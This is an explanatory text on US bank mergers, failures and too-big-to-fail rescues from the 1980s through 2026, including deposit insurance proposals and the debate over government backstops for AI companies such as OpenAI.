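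However, the number of bankers made only a small difference. The published coefficients imply that an outside takeover raised foundings by about 6 percent in an area with an average number of bankers and by about 8 percent in an area one standard deviation above the average. The result was barely statistically significant. The measure of bankers is also crude, because it counts all employees of listed banks headquartered in the area, including a national bank's tellers in other states. The study did not trace who founded the new banks or why.

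Allen Berger and three co-authors had offered a more ordinary explanation in 1999. They found that new banks were more likely to open after mergers, and suggested that the founders were serving neglected customers. Large banks devote a smaller share of their assets to small-business loans, and mergers disrupt service. Berger's team included mergers between banks that already belonged to the same company because these can disrupt service too. Marquis and Lounsbury left them out because such mergers bring in no outsider.

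Both studies find that mergers lead to new banks, but they explain it differently. Foundings also rose after takeovers by local banks, which customer neglect would explain but resistance to outside owners would not. Foundings rose more after takeovers by outside banks, which fits both explanations, because a distant owner may change lending rules more than a local one. Deciding between the explanations would take evidence on who the founders were and which customers followed them.

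Researchers also disagreed about whether mergers encouraged or discouraged new banks. Steven Seelig and Timothy Critchfield found in 1999 that mergers discouraged them. William Keeton, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, criticised the methods of both earlier teams in 2000 and concluded that mergers encouraged new banks. In Jeon and Miller's data for 1969 to 1998, states with more mergers had more new charters in the following years, which supports Keeton. Jeon and Miller add that high takeover prices may have tempted founders to open a bank in order to sell it.

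### Commercial bank failures of the 1980s

In its history of the period, the FDIC counts 1,617 commercial and savings banks that failed or needed its money to avoid failure between 1980 and 1994. Their losses came mainly from bad loans. Most had shorter loans than thrifts did, and fewer lost heavily when interest rates rose. The failures followed regional slumps, with farm banks failing in the mid-1980s, oil-state banks a little later, and banks in New England and California after property prices fell around 1990.

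Texas was hit hardest, with 425 commercial bank failures between 1980 and 1989. Its banks had lent heavily to oil companies during the price boom of the 1970s. When oil prices weakened after 1981, many began lending on office buildings and land, and some competed with the state's thrifts for the same projects. Oil then fell below $15 a barrel in 1986, and property values collapsed. Cullen/Frost was the only one of the state's ten largest banking companies to get through the decade without federal help or a new owner. Out-of-state companies bought many of the others after Texas dropped its ban on outside ownership.

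Until late in the crisis, Texas law had also confined each bank to one office, a rule known as unit banking, but there is little evidence that this caused the failures. A 1992 study by Orley Amos, which Jeon and Miller summarise, found that states with more oil and gas production and less stable economies had higher failure rates in 1982–88, while branching rules made little difference. In 1994 Richard Cebula found fewer failures in states with limited branching, but he grouped unit-banking states with those that allowed statewide branching, so his result doesn't isolate the effect of unit banking. Branches within Texas would have done little to diversify a bank when the whole state was in a slump. Offices in other states might have helped more, but interstate banking had barely begun.

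### New banks in two waves of failure

Banks had been opening at a fast pace just before the failures began. In 1980 the Comptroller of the Currency largely stopped rejecting applications on the grounds that a town already had enough banks, and founders opened about 2,800 banks in the 1980s. The next large wave of failures, after the financial crisis of 2008, also followed a period of easy entry. The FDIC counted 489 failures between 2008 and 2013, many of them in states such as Georgia and Florida, where banks had financed a building boom. In both waves, recently opened banks failed at more than twice the rate of others.

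| New banks | Share that failed | Comparison group | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered 1980–89, followed to 1994 (FDIC) | 16.2% | banks open at the end of 1979 | 7.6% |
| New banks in 1988–94 (DeYoung), predicted | 19.7% | established banks of similar size | 8.9% |
| Chartered 2000–08, followed to 2015 (FDIC) | 12.8% | small established banks | 4.9% |

The rates in different rows are not directly comparable because the studies followed banks for different lengths of time. The gap between new and older banks may also have causes other than worse management. Founders tend to open banks in fast-growing places, where demand for credit is strong and property prices can later fall furthest. A new bank must also build its loan book within a few years, so a large share of its loans may date from just before the slump.

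*Learn by Doing or Learn by Failing?* (DeVaughn and Leary, 2016) counts 2,724 commercial banks that opened between 1984 and 1998. By the end of 1998, 259 of them (9.5 percent) had failed, 905 had merged into other banks and 1,560 were still independent. The failure rate is lower than the FDIC's 16.2 percent partly because many of these banks opened in the calmer 1990s.

### Stricter rules for a bank's first years

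Regulators know that young banks fail more often, so they supervise them more strictly at first. The strict period lasted three years for the banks in DeVaughn and Leary's study, and the rules depended on the charter the founders chose. The Comptroller supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks.

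| Supervisor | Minimum capital, % of assets | Deadline for making a profit | Examinations in the early years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 8 | end of the third year | at least once a year |
| Federal Reserve | 9 | none | after the first and third quarters, then every six months until the bank earns a good rating |
| Comptroller | 5 | none | once a year, sometimes every 18 months |

After three years, the required capital could drop to as little as 4 percent. DeVaughn and Leary suspected that strict early rules would backfire, because a bank allowed to make only simple, safe loans learns little about judging difficult ones and must still compete once the restrictions end. They expected lightly supervised national banks to fail more often at first and less often later.

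They estimated each bank's failure rate, meaning its chance of failing at a given moment if it has survived until then, with the formula

failure rate = exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where the *x* terms describe the bank's supervisor, age, size, finances and surroundings. Exponentiating a coefficient gives the ratio between two groups' failure rates. In the first three years, the coefficient for national banks was 1.60 higher than for FDIC-supervised banks, so they failed at about exp(1.60) ≈ 5 times the rate of similar FDIC-supervised banks. Banks under the Federal Reserve failed at about 4 times that rate, despite having the highest capital requirement. After the seventh year, national banks failed at less than a quarter of the rate of FDIC-supervised ones.

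DeVaughn and Leary concluded that strict early rules "merely delay the inevitable". But they found no difference between the groups when they first compared them from the fourth year onward. The reversal appeared only after they set aside years four to seven as a period of adjustment. They justified the four-year lag partly with a study of professional baseball, in which new management practices took about four years to improve results. The lag is plausible, but a different one might have changed the finding.

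The same reversal could happen without any learning. Suppose the Comptroller let in more weak founders. Many of their banks would fail within three years, and the national banks that remained after seven years would be unusually strong. FDIC-supervised banks would still include weak ones that the rules had kept from failing. Founders also chose their supervisor, and those who planned to take risks had reason to pick the one that required 5 percent capital instead of 8 or 9.

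Failure-rate ratios do not show how many banks failed in each period, so FDIC-supervised banks may have failed less often over their whole lives, rather than just later. The model estimates that these banks became more likely to fail after year seven, but only relative to the general decline in failure as banks age. Their actual failure rate may not have risen. Robert DeYoung thought that higher starting capital would prevent more early failures but warned that a large increase would shut out too many founders.

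The FDIC did the opposite of what DeVaughn and Leary recommend. In August 2009, after many young banks had failed, it extended its strict period from three years to seven. It returned to three years in 2016. The longer period also applied to young FDIC-supervised banks that were already open, so it covered many founded in the mid-2000s. Hardly any new banks opened while it was in force.

### Why so few banks opened after 2010

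An average of more than 100 new banks opened each year between 1990 and 2008. From 2010 the number dropped to about three a year. Bankers' associations blamed regulation, including the FDIC's seven-year rule and the many new requirements that followed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis. A small bank has few customers to share the expense of a compliance officer's salary.

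Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, concluded in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that at least 75 percent of the decline in bank openings after the crisis would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were very low and demand for loans was weak. They estimated how economic conditions had affected openings since 1976 and used the estimates to predict openings after the crisis under unchanged rules.

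Low interest rates hurt a new bank in two ways. When Treasury bills pay 5 percent, a bank that pays savers 2 percent earns 3 points on their money before it makes any loan. When bills pay 0.1 percent, it earns only 0.1 points even if it pays savers nothing. A new bank also earns less on the capital it has not yet lent. At 5 percent, $20 million in Treasury bills earns $1 million a year towards rent and salaries, compared with $20,000 at 0.1 percent.

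Roisin McCord and Edward Prescott, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, were less willing to dismiss regulation. They pointed out in 2014 that founders had kept opening banks through earlier downturns, including the failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the halt after 2010 had no precedent in the previous 50 years or so. Neither side could test its explanation cleanly, because rates fell and rules tightened at almost the same time across the whole country. Economists therefore could not compare one group of states with another, which is how they had studied branching.

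Later events suggest that low interest rates don't explain why bank openings stayed low. Short-term rates rose above 5 percent in 2023, yet fewer than 20 new banks opened in each year from 2017 to 2024. The return to a three-year strict period in 2016 did not revive openings either, though it removed only one of the rules that founders complained about. Adams and Gramlich's estimate may still be right for the years up to 2013, because the cause of the initial decline may differ from what has kept openings low since. Would-be founders may have turned to financial technology firms, which can lend or move money without a bank charter, and investors who remember the failures of 2008–13 may want higher returns.

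The Comptroller's office received 14 applications for new national charters in 2025, almost as many as in the previous four years combined. In December 2025 it conditionally approved five national trust banks for firms that deal in digital assets. Three of the five already operated under state charters, and these trust banks do not take insured deposits, so the approvals will add little to the number of insured banks. The FDIC's shorter timetable for applications took effect in August 2026, too late to have affected the openings counted so far.

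Mergers still far outnumber openings. If the number of insured banks kept shrinking as fast as it did in the nine months to June 2026, it would halve in about 17 years, even with no failures.

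## Rescues of large banks and mortgage companies, 1984 to 2023

When thrifts failed, the government repaid savers the deposits it had promised to insure. In several rescues of larger firms, it also repaid lenders it had promised nothing. Each rescue gave lenders to other large firms more reason to expect the same, and this implicit guarantee lets those firms borrow more cheaply. Its effect on risk-taking depends partly on whom the government saves: depositors, other lenders, shareholders or managers.

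### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and the country's seventh largest, set out in the mid-1970s to become one of the biggest lenders to business. Its commercial and industrial loans grew by 180 percent between 1976 and 1981, nearly three times as fast as Citibank's, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. Illinois was a unit-banking state, so Continental could not collect household savings through branches and relied on large certificates of deposit and loans from other banks. Most of that money was far above the insurance limit of $100,000, so the depositors and banks that supplied it had good reason to watch Continental.

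For years Continental looked sound. Its return on equity from 1977 to 1981 was the second highest among the ten largest banks, and one rating agency still gave it the top rating in March 1982. Four months later Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank, failed. Continental had bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, many of whose loans were nearly worthless. Investors then demanded much higher rates on Continental's certificates of deposit, and the bank turned to foreign lenders. In May 1984 rumours that Continental was going bankrupt started a run overseas. Within days it had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve.

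Sixteen banks arranged a $4.5 billion loan, but it did not stop the run. The regulators then arranged $2 billion of new funds, and the FDIC promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount they were owed. After two months without finding a buyer, the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans, supplied $1 billion of capital and acquired 80 percent of the company. It removed the top managers and the board. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but the parent company's bondholders lost nothing. The FDIC had wanted to put the capital directly into the bank, which would have left those bondholders exposed to losses, but the parent's agreements with them ruled that out.

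The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, or 3.3 percent of Continental's assets, while several smaller banks that failed later in the decade cost it more than 9 percent of theirs. The precedent was more important than the cost. Shortly before the rescue, the FDIC had begun testing "modified payoffs", in which uninsured depositors at a failed bank received only what its assets were likely to fetch. The agency was hoping to restore market discipline, but it dropped the programme after Continental. Uninsured depositors at small banks still sometimes lost money. From 1986 to 1991, the failed banks where the FDIC paid off only insured deposits had average assets of about $65 million, compared with $200 million for those where it protected all depositors.

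In September 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency indicated to Congress that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail in the ordinary way. Critics quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* objected that such banks could borrow more cheaply than their rivals and would take more risk. Continental's growth is poor evidence that protection leads banks to take more risk, because it came before the rescue and before any official had identified a group of protected banks.

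### How an expected rescue changes the price of debt

The bank in the basic example has debts of 96, capital of 4, and a choice between the safe book (104 for certain) and the risky one (120 or 80). Suppose none of the debt is insured, but lenders think the government will repay them in full with probability *p* if the bank fails. Let *D* be the amount the bank promises them.

1. Half the time the risky book succeeds and lenders get *D*. The other half, they get *D* with probability *p* and share the remaining 80 with probability 1 − *p*. On average they receive *D*(1 + *p*)/2 + 40(1 − *p*).
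2. Lenders accept the promise if this average equals the 96 they put in.
3. The owners keep 120 − *D* half the time, so they expect (120 − *D*)/2. The safe book would give them 8. The two are equal when *D* = 104.
4. Putting 104 into the lenders' condition gives 52(1 + *p*) + 40(1 − *p*) = 96, or 92 + 12*p* = 96, so *p* = 1/3.

Once lenders think a rescue is more likely than one in three, the owners prefer the risky book.

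| Chance of rescue | Lenders ask for | Owners expect from risky book | Government expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 104 | 8 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 101.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 96 | 12 | 8 |

In every row, the government's expected payment equals the owners' gain over the 4 they would get without a rescue. The rescue money goes to the lenders, but they have already passed its expected value on to the owners by charging less interest. Shareholders can therefore profit from the expectation of a rescue even if the rescue itself would leave them with nothing, as Continental's rescue did.

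More capital raises the threshold. If the owners supply *K*, they prefer the risky book when *p* exceeds 4/(16 − *K*). The threshold is one half for a bank with capital of 8, and at 12 the owners do not prefer the risky book even if a rescue is certain. The threshold also depends on whether the owners keep the bank's charter in a rescue. If the charter is worth 4 to them and they lose it whenever the bank fails, they gamble only when *p* is above 0.6. If a rescue lets them keep it, the threshold drops to about 0.46.

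As with uninsured depositors, this holds only if lenders can see which portfolio the bank has chosen. An expected rescue therefore does the most damage where lenders would otherwise have watched the bank closely.

### The 1991 law

By 1991 bank failures had drained the FDIC's own fund, and Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The act limited forbearance by tying supervisors' actions to a bank's capital. As capital falls, supervisors must restrict the bank's growth and dividends, and when tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets, they must generally close the bank within 90 days. If its accounts are accurate, a bank closed at that point can still repay everyone it owes.

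The act also required premiums that rise with risk. These began in 1993, but in 1996 Congress stopped the FDIC from charging the best-rated banks while its fund was above 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For most of the following decade more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing, so their premiums again did not depend on the risks they took.

Third, the act required the FDIC to handle each failure by the method that costs its fund least. Before 1991 the FDIC could ignore cost if it judged a bank "essential" to its community, and it had used that clause for Continental. The act allows an exception for systemic risk, the danger that one failure will set off others. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

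In its 1997 history, the FDIC noted that no very large bank had failed since the act, so nobody knew how regulators would respond if one did. Regulators used the exception in 2008 and again in 2023. The failures of 2008 to 2013 cost the fund about $73 billion, and the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) concluded in 2011 that the early-closure rule had not prevented widespread losses. The rule relies on reported capital, which tends to fall only after loans have gone bad, and by then it is often too late to prevent losses.

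### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid. Private shareholders owned both companies, and the securities stated that the government did not back them. Investors widely believed that it did, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's Financial Status* notes. They had some reason to, since each company had a charter from Congress, a public purpose and a credit line at the Treasury.

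Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated in 2005 that this belief let the two companies borrow at about 0.4 percentage points less than comparable private firms. On $1 trillion of debt, that difference saves $4 billion a year. He found that the advantage lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points, so shareholders kept much of the benefit.

Cheap debt also let the companies operate with little capital. The legal minimum was 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed, or $4.5 million for every $1 billion. From 1971 to 2007 Fannie Mae lost an average of 0.04 percent of its mortgages a year, and at that rate the minimum would have covered eleven years of losses. From 2008 to 2011 it lost an average of 0.52 percent a year, which was more than the minimum capital. Uninsured lenders who expected to bear those losses would probably have demanded more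 capital.

On September 6, 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac put both companies into conservatorship, taking control of them but keeping them running. At the time, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgage debt, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015). The Treasury promised to cover any shortfall in their net worth and had put in about $187 billion by 2012. In return it took preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock.

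Every lender was repaid, including holders of subordinated debt, who had agreed to be paid after other creditors, so those who had disregarded the companies' disclaimers turned out to be right. The regulator replaced both chief executives. Existing shareholders lost their dividends and almost all of their shares' value, but the government never cancelled the shares. Frame and colleagues judged that the takeover had achieved its immediate aim of keeping mortgage lending going, but noted that officials had meant it to be temporary and that it was still in place more than six years later.

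### The large banks in 2008

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Bear Stearns's lenders lost nothing, and its shareholders received $10 a share, down from more than $150 a year earlier. On September 15 the government let a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and its lenders lost heavily. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, in return for 79.9 percent of its equity. These two decisions gave lenders reason to lower their estimate of *p* and then raise it again within a week. *Origins of Too Big to Fail Policy* reports that writers often cite Continental as the precedent for these rescues.

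Lenders to commercial banks also fared unevenly. On September 25 the FDIC closed Washington Mutual and sold it to JPMorgan Chase under the least-cost rule. No depositors lost money, but bondholders did. Four days later regulators used the systemic-risk exception for the first time, to support a sale of Wachovia that would have protected its bondholders. Wells Fargo instead bought Wachovia without the FDIC's help.

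In October the Treasury announced that it would invest $125 billion in nine large banking companies, including some that had not asked for it. The FDIC guaranteed banks' new senior debt for a fee and insured business checking accounts without limit. Citigroup and Bank of America later received more capital. The rescues protected all lenders to these companies. Shareholders kept their stakes, though diluted, whereas Continental's shareholders had lost theirs. Most top managers kept their jobs at first.

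The Treasury eventually got back about $275 billion on the $245 billion it had invested in banks of all sizes. The investments still included a subsidy, because the Treasury took a large risk that private investors would have charged far more to bear. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales calculated in 2010 that the October plan had raised the value of the largest banks' debt and shares by about $130 billion, with much of the gain going to bondholders. They put the expected cost to taxpayers at $21 billion to $44 billion.

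### The 2010 law

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created a way to close a large financial company without a rescue or an ordinary bankruptcy. Under its orderly liquidation authority, the FDIC can take over the company and keep its essential business going. Shareholders and unsecured lenders must bear the losses, and the FDIC must dismiss the managers responsible. The Treasury can lend money to the process, but if the company's assets don't cover the loan, other large financial companies must repay the rest. The act also requires the largest companies to write plans for their own failure, and it bars the Federal Reserve from emergency lending to a single failing firm.

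A later Federal Reserve rule requires the parent companies of the largest banks to have enough long-term debt to absorb losses, an arrangement known as bail-in. To see how this could work in the basic example, suppose the bank funds itself with 4 of capital, 80 of deposits and 16 of long-term debt. If the risky book returns 80, depositors are repaid in full, the long-term lenders lose everything, and nobody needs a rescue. To make up for that possible loss, the lenders would want 32 in the good case. The owners would then keep 120 − 80 − 32 = 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so they would choose the safe book, which leaves them 8.

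This works only if lenders believe that a future government will let them take the loss. Nobody has yet used the liquidation authority. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, wrote in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that it remained to be seen whether governments would have the resolve to use it.

### Measuring the subsidy

An implicit guarantee has no contract or price. As the American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* points out, it consists of creditors' beliefs, so economists have to infer it from market prices and ratings.

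One method is to measure how share prices move when news of a guarantee breaks. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that after the Comptroller's 1984 remarks about the eleven largest banks, those banks' shares rose by an average of 1.3 percent, adjusted for market movements, while some other banks' shares fell. This method captures only the change in investors' beliefs that day, which would be small if they had already inferred a guarantee from Continental's rescue four months earlier.

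Credit ratings also provide evidence of expected government support. Donald Morgan and Kevin Stiroh found in 2005 that after the remarks, agencies rated the new bonds of the eleven banks about one notch higher relative to those of other banks. They also found that investors still seemed to expect support in the 1990s, after the 1991 law. Some agencies rate a bank both by itself and with likely government help, and the difference between the two ratings shows how much support they expect. In 2013 Moody's stopped adding government support to its ratings of the parent companies of the largest American banks.

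Most research compares the interest that large and small banks pay on bonds. Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton found that the largest institutions paid an average of about 0.3 percentage points less between 1990 and 2012, after allowing for risk. They found no similar pattern outside finance, which suggests that lenders were not just favoring large firms because their bonds are easier to sell.

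Estimates of the subsidy in the years after the crisis disagree. The International Monetary Fund valued the subsidy to large American banks at up to $70 billion a year in 2011 and 2012. In all 42 statistical models that the Government Accountability Office ran in 2014, large banks paid less to borrow than small banks of similar risk in 2008 and 2009. In more than half of the models, they paid more from 2011 to 2013. Acharya and his co-authors concluded that the 2010 law had not ended the expectation of government support.

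The strongest evidence of a decline in expected bailouts comes from comparing the same banks over time. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that the largest American banking companies paid about 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency. They attribute the increase to lenders expecting much larger losses if one of these companies came close to failing.

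A rough formula shows how large a change in belief this implies. The extra interest that lenders ask for, above a safe rate, is approximately

spread = *q* × *L* × (1 − *p*),

where *q* is the chance of insolvency, *L* the share lenders would lose without help, and *p* the chance of rescue. If only *p* changed, a spread 2.7 times as high means that 1 − *p* became 2.7 times as large. Lenders who had put the chance of rescue at 80 percent would now put it at 46 percent. Since 1 − *p* cannot exceed 1, the original *p* must have been at least 63 percent. Both 80 and 63 percent are well above the one-third at which the owners in the example start to gamble, and so is 46.

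The spread could also have risen without any change in *p* if lenders learned in 2008 that they would lose more in a failure than they had thought, or if they now charge more for the same risk. The comparison covers only the very largest companies, and it measures lenders' beliefs in years when none of those companies failed.

### Did protected banks take more risk?

A lower price of debt shows that owners had a reason to gamble, but the evidence on whether they did is less consistent. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared banks that the government approved for capital in 2008 and 2009 with applicants it did not approve. The approved banks went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. Their capital ratios still improved, because the ratios treat all assets in the same broad class alike. However, regulators chose which banks to approve, so the two groups may have differed in other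 ways.

Germany provides a cleaner test because its government withdrew a guarantee. Under a 2001 agreement with the European Commission, public savings banks were to lose state backing for new debt. Reint Gropp and two co-authors found that the savings banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers, while other German banks did not. The savings banks were small and publicly owned, so the finding is limited evidence about Citigroup.

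In another study, however, Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found that banks likely to be rescued took no more risk than others unless the state owned them. The study covered banks in many rich countries. The competitors of the protected banks did take more risk. A protected bank with cheap funding can undercut its rivals, which makes their charters less valuable and gives them less reason to be cautious. The protected bank's own charter becomes more valuable, which may offset the temptation to gamble. On this account, a rescue policy can make banking riskier even if the protected banks take no extra risk.

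### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups, which often kept millions of dollars there between funding rounds. According to a Newsmax opinion column, *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete* (2026), about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and only 35 percent of its assets were loans. Most of the rest was in government and agency bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, SVB had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Its reported capital still put it in the highest category under the 1991 law, much as thrifts had looked solvent in 1981 when their mortgages were counted at face value.

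On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the next morning they asked for about $100 billion more. Regulators closed SVB on March 10. Two days later, New York regulators closed Signature Bank, where most deposits were also uninsured. Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) compared SVB with Continental Illinois because both had a concentrated group of depositors with balances above the insured limit.

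On March 12 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used the systemic-risk exception for both banks. All depositors got access to their full balances the next day. Shareholders and some unsecured bondholders were not protected, and senior managers lost their jobs. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against government bonds at face value, so that banks would not have to sell the bonds at a loss to pay depositors. The FDIC estimated that year that covering the uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion. As the 1991 law requires, it recovered this through a special charge on other banks, mainly the largest.

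| Rescue | Uninsured depositors | Other lenders | Shareholders | Top managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | repaid | repaid | lost nearly everything | removed |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | had none | repaid | lost nearly all value, kept their shares | chief executives replaced |
| Large banks given capital, 2008 | repaid | repaid | diluted | mostly stayed at first |
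| SVB and Signature, 2023 | repaid | many unprotected | lost everything | removed |

The 2023 rescue was narrower than Continental's because bondholders could lose money. But nearly all of SVB's funding came from depositors, so protecting them removed most of the market discipline. When First National Bank of Lindsay, a small Oklahoma bank, failed in October 2024, the FDIC at first paid depositors only half of what they had above the insurance limit. A company with $2 million to deposit therefore has a reason to choose a bank whose failure would most worry federal officials. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, has said that the exception creates the perception of a two-tier system, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*.

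### Proposals to insure more deposits

Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 during the 2008 crisis and made the increase permanent in 2010. In May 2023 the FDIC outlined options for raising the limit for everyone, removing it, or raising it only for business payment accounts, and said it preferred the last. Companies need these accounts to pay wages and suppliers, and the money in them is harder to split among several banks than household savings.

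Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks followed this approach, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported as a way to offset the perceived guarantee behind the biggest banks. Their first bill would have insured up to $10 million in business accounts that pay no interest. The March 2026 version would give the FDIC six months to choose a limit between $250,000 and $5 million (Mueller, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*). House Republicans introduced three related bills on the same day, including one for emergency guarantees of transaction accounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills*).

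Large banks called the $10 million version "a solution in search of a problem". Jealous objected in *A "Main Street" Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street* that the new version would cover banks with more than $100 billion of assets, and that most small businesses have deposits well below the existing limit. The bill would exempt banks with less than $10 billion of assets from higher premiums for ten years, so larger banks would bear the cost at first.

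SVB's ten largest depositors had $13.3 billion there, and a $5 million insurance limit would have covered only $50 million of it, or 0.4 percent. The Newsmax column argues that SVB might have survived with a higher limit, since its bonds would have paid out in full at maturity. Full insurance might have prevented the run, but the bank would still have owned low-yielding bonds whose losses nearly equalled its equity while it paid rising rates on deposits. Many thrifts that stayed open in that position in the early 1980s became more expensive to close.

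Depositors can already insure more than the $250,000 limit through reciprocal deposit networks. A bank in such a network can, for example, divide a customer's $5 million among 20 banks, so that all of it is insured, and receive the same amount in deposits from other banks' customers. A housing law passed in July 2026 gave small banks more room to use these networks. Williams (2026), in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*, described the change as helping them compete for large corporate and municipal depositors. The FDIC has since adopted an interim rule on such deposits, according to Hare and colleagues. A group of community banks also plans to sell private insurance for deposits above the limit, though sceptics quoted by Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, say that earlier private schemes have a spotty history.

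Hill has suggested a smaller change to the least-cost rule. Congress could let the FDIC choose a method that costs very slightly more than the cheapest one, ABA Banking Journal reported in June 2026. The FDIC could then sometimes protect uninsured depositors at a small bank without a systemic risk declaration. This would treat depositors at small banks more like those at large ones, but give them less reason to watch their banks.

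He also wants the FDIC to charge less for the insurance it already provides. In June 2026 the agency proposed lower premiums and lighter failure-planning requirements for big banks, citing the health of its fund (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Congress ended premiums for most banks in 1996 for similar reasons. But the fund's balance reflects how many banks have failed recently and is a poor measure of the risks banks are taking now.

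A new kind of bank has again raised the question of an implicit guarantee. The GENIUS Act of 2025 regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Under the act, the FDIC would apparently wind up an uninsured national bank that issued them, but the act does not specify who would pay. Hill told a House committee in December 2026 that the insurance fund should not pay, because uninsured banks do not contribute to it, according to The Block's *FDIC chair says insurance fund should not cover uninsured stablecoin-issuing bank failures* (2026). He asked Congress to clarify the law. It is also unclear whether deposit insurance covers the reserves behind stablecoins, and ABA Banking Journal reported that Hill wanted this settled before a bank fails, "when different parties may have different expectations".

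## Government support for AI firms in 2025 and 2026

No law requires the government to repay people who lend to AI companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed to spending far more than it earns, and some of the firms that supply its computing power have borrowed heavily to do so. Since late 2025, company executives, White House officials and members of Congress have argued publicly about what the government would do if one of these firms failed. The table sorts the results so far.

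| Kind of support | Main examples | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit guarantee | federal "backstop" for loans to buy AI chips | OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea and withdrew it; the White House ruled out a bailout |
| Public ownership | 10 percent of Intel; a reported 5 percent of OpenAI | the government owns the Intel shares; the OpenAI stake is only a proposal |
| Purchases and subsidies | defence contracts; 35 percent tax credit for chip factories | both exist; OpenAI wants the credit to cover data centres too |
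| Relief from liability | a year of leniency after cyberattacks | a White House task force has recommended it |
| Expectation alone | belief that the economy depends on AI investment | no official has promised anything |

### A federal "backstop" for AI chips

At a conference on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the government could help pay for AI chips by providing "the backstop, the guarantee" behind the loans. She said a guarantee would lower the interest rate and let the buyer borrow a larger share of the price.

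Suppose the chips cost 100, the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of failing within a year, and the lender could then resell them for 40. If safe loans pay no interest, a lender who lends the buyer 90 must charge about 6.2 percent interest to break even. With a full government guarantee, the lender breaks even without charging any interest. The government expects to lose 5, because it has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the 50 that resale doesn't cover. The lender also no longer has a reason to care whether the buyer put in 10 of its own money or 40.

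Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added in the post, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, so if one failed, others would take its place.

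Altman also explained a remark from an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, in which he had said that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He said he had meant catastrophes whose damage might be too large for anyone else to cover, such as an attacker using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure. A loan guarantee would pay OpenAI's lenders, whereas disaster insurance would pay the victims, although it could also spare the company from damages it might otherwise owe.

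The denials did not rule out other kinds of help. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists two earlier requests. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the rest of the AI supply chain. Altman acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories, though not for data centres.

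Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Altman on January 29, 2026. She asked how OpenAI would meet commitments of nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years after losing $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and when it would seek public money. She called loan guarantees an important tool for supporting critical industries, but objected that taxpayers might carry OpenAI's risk while its executives and investors kept the profit. She also said that the White House had never answered her November letter asking whether it planned to support AI companies.

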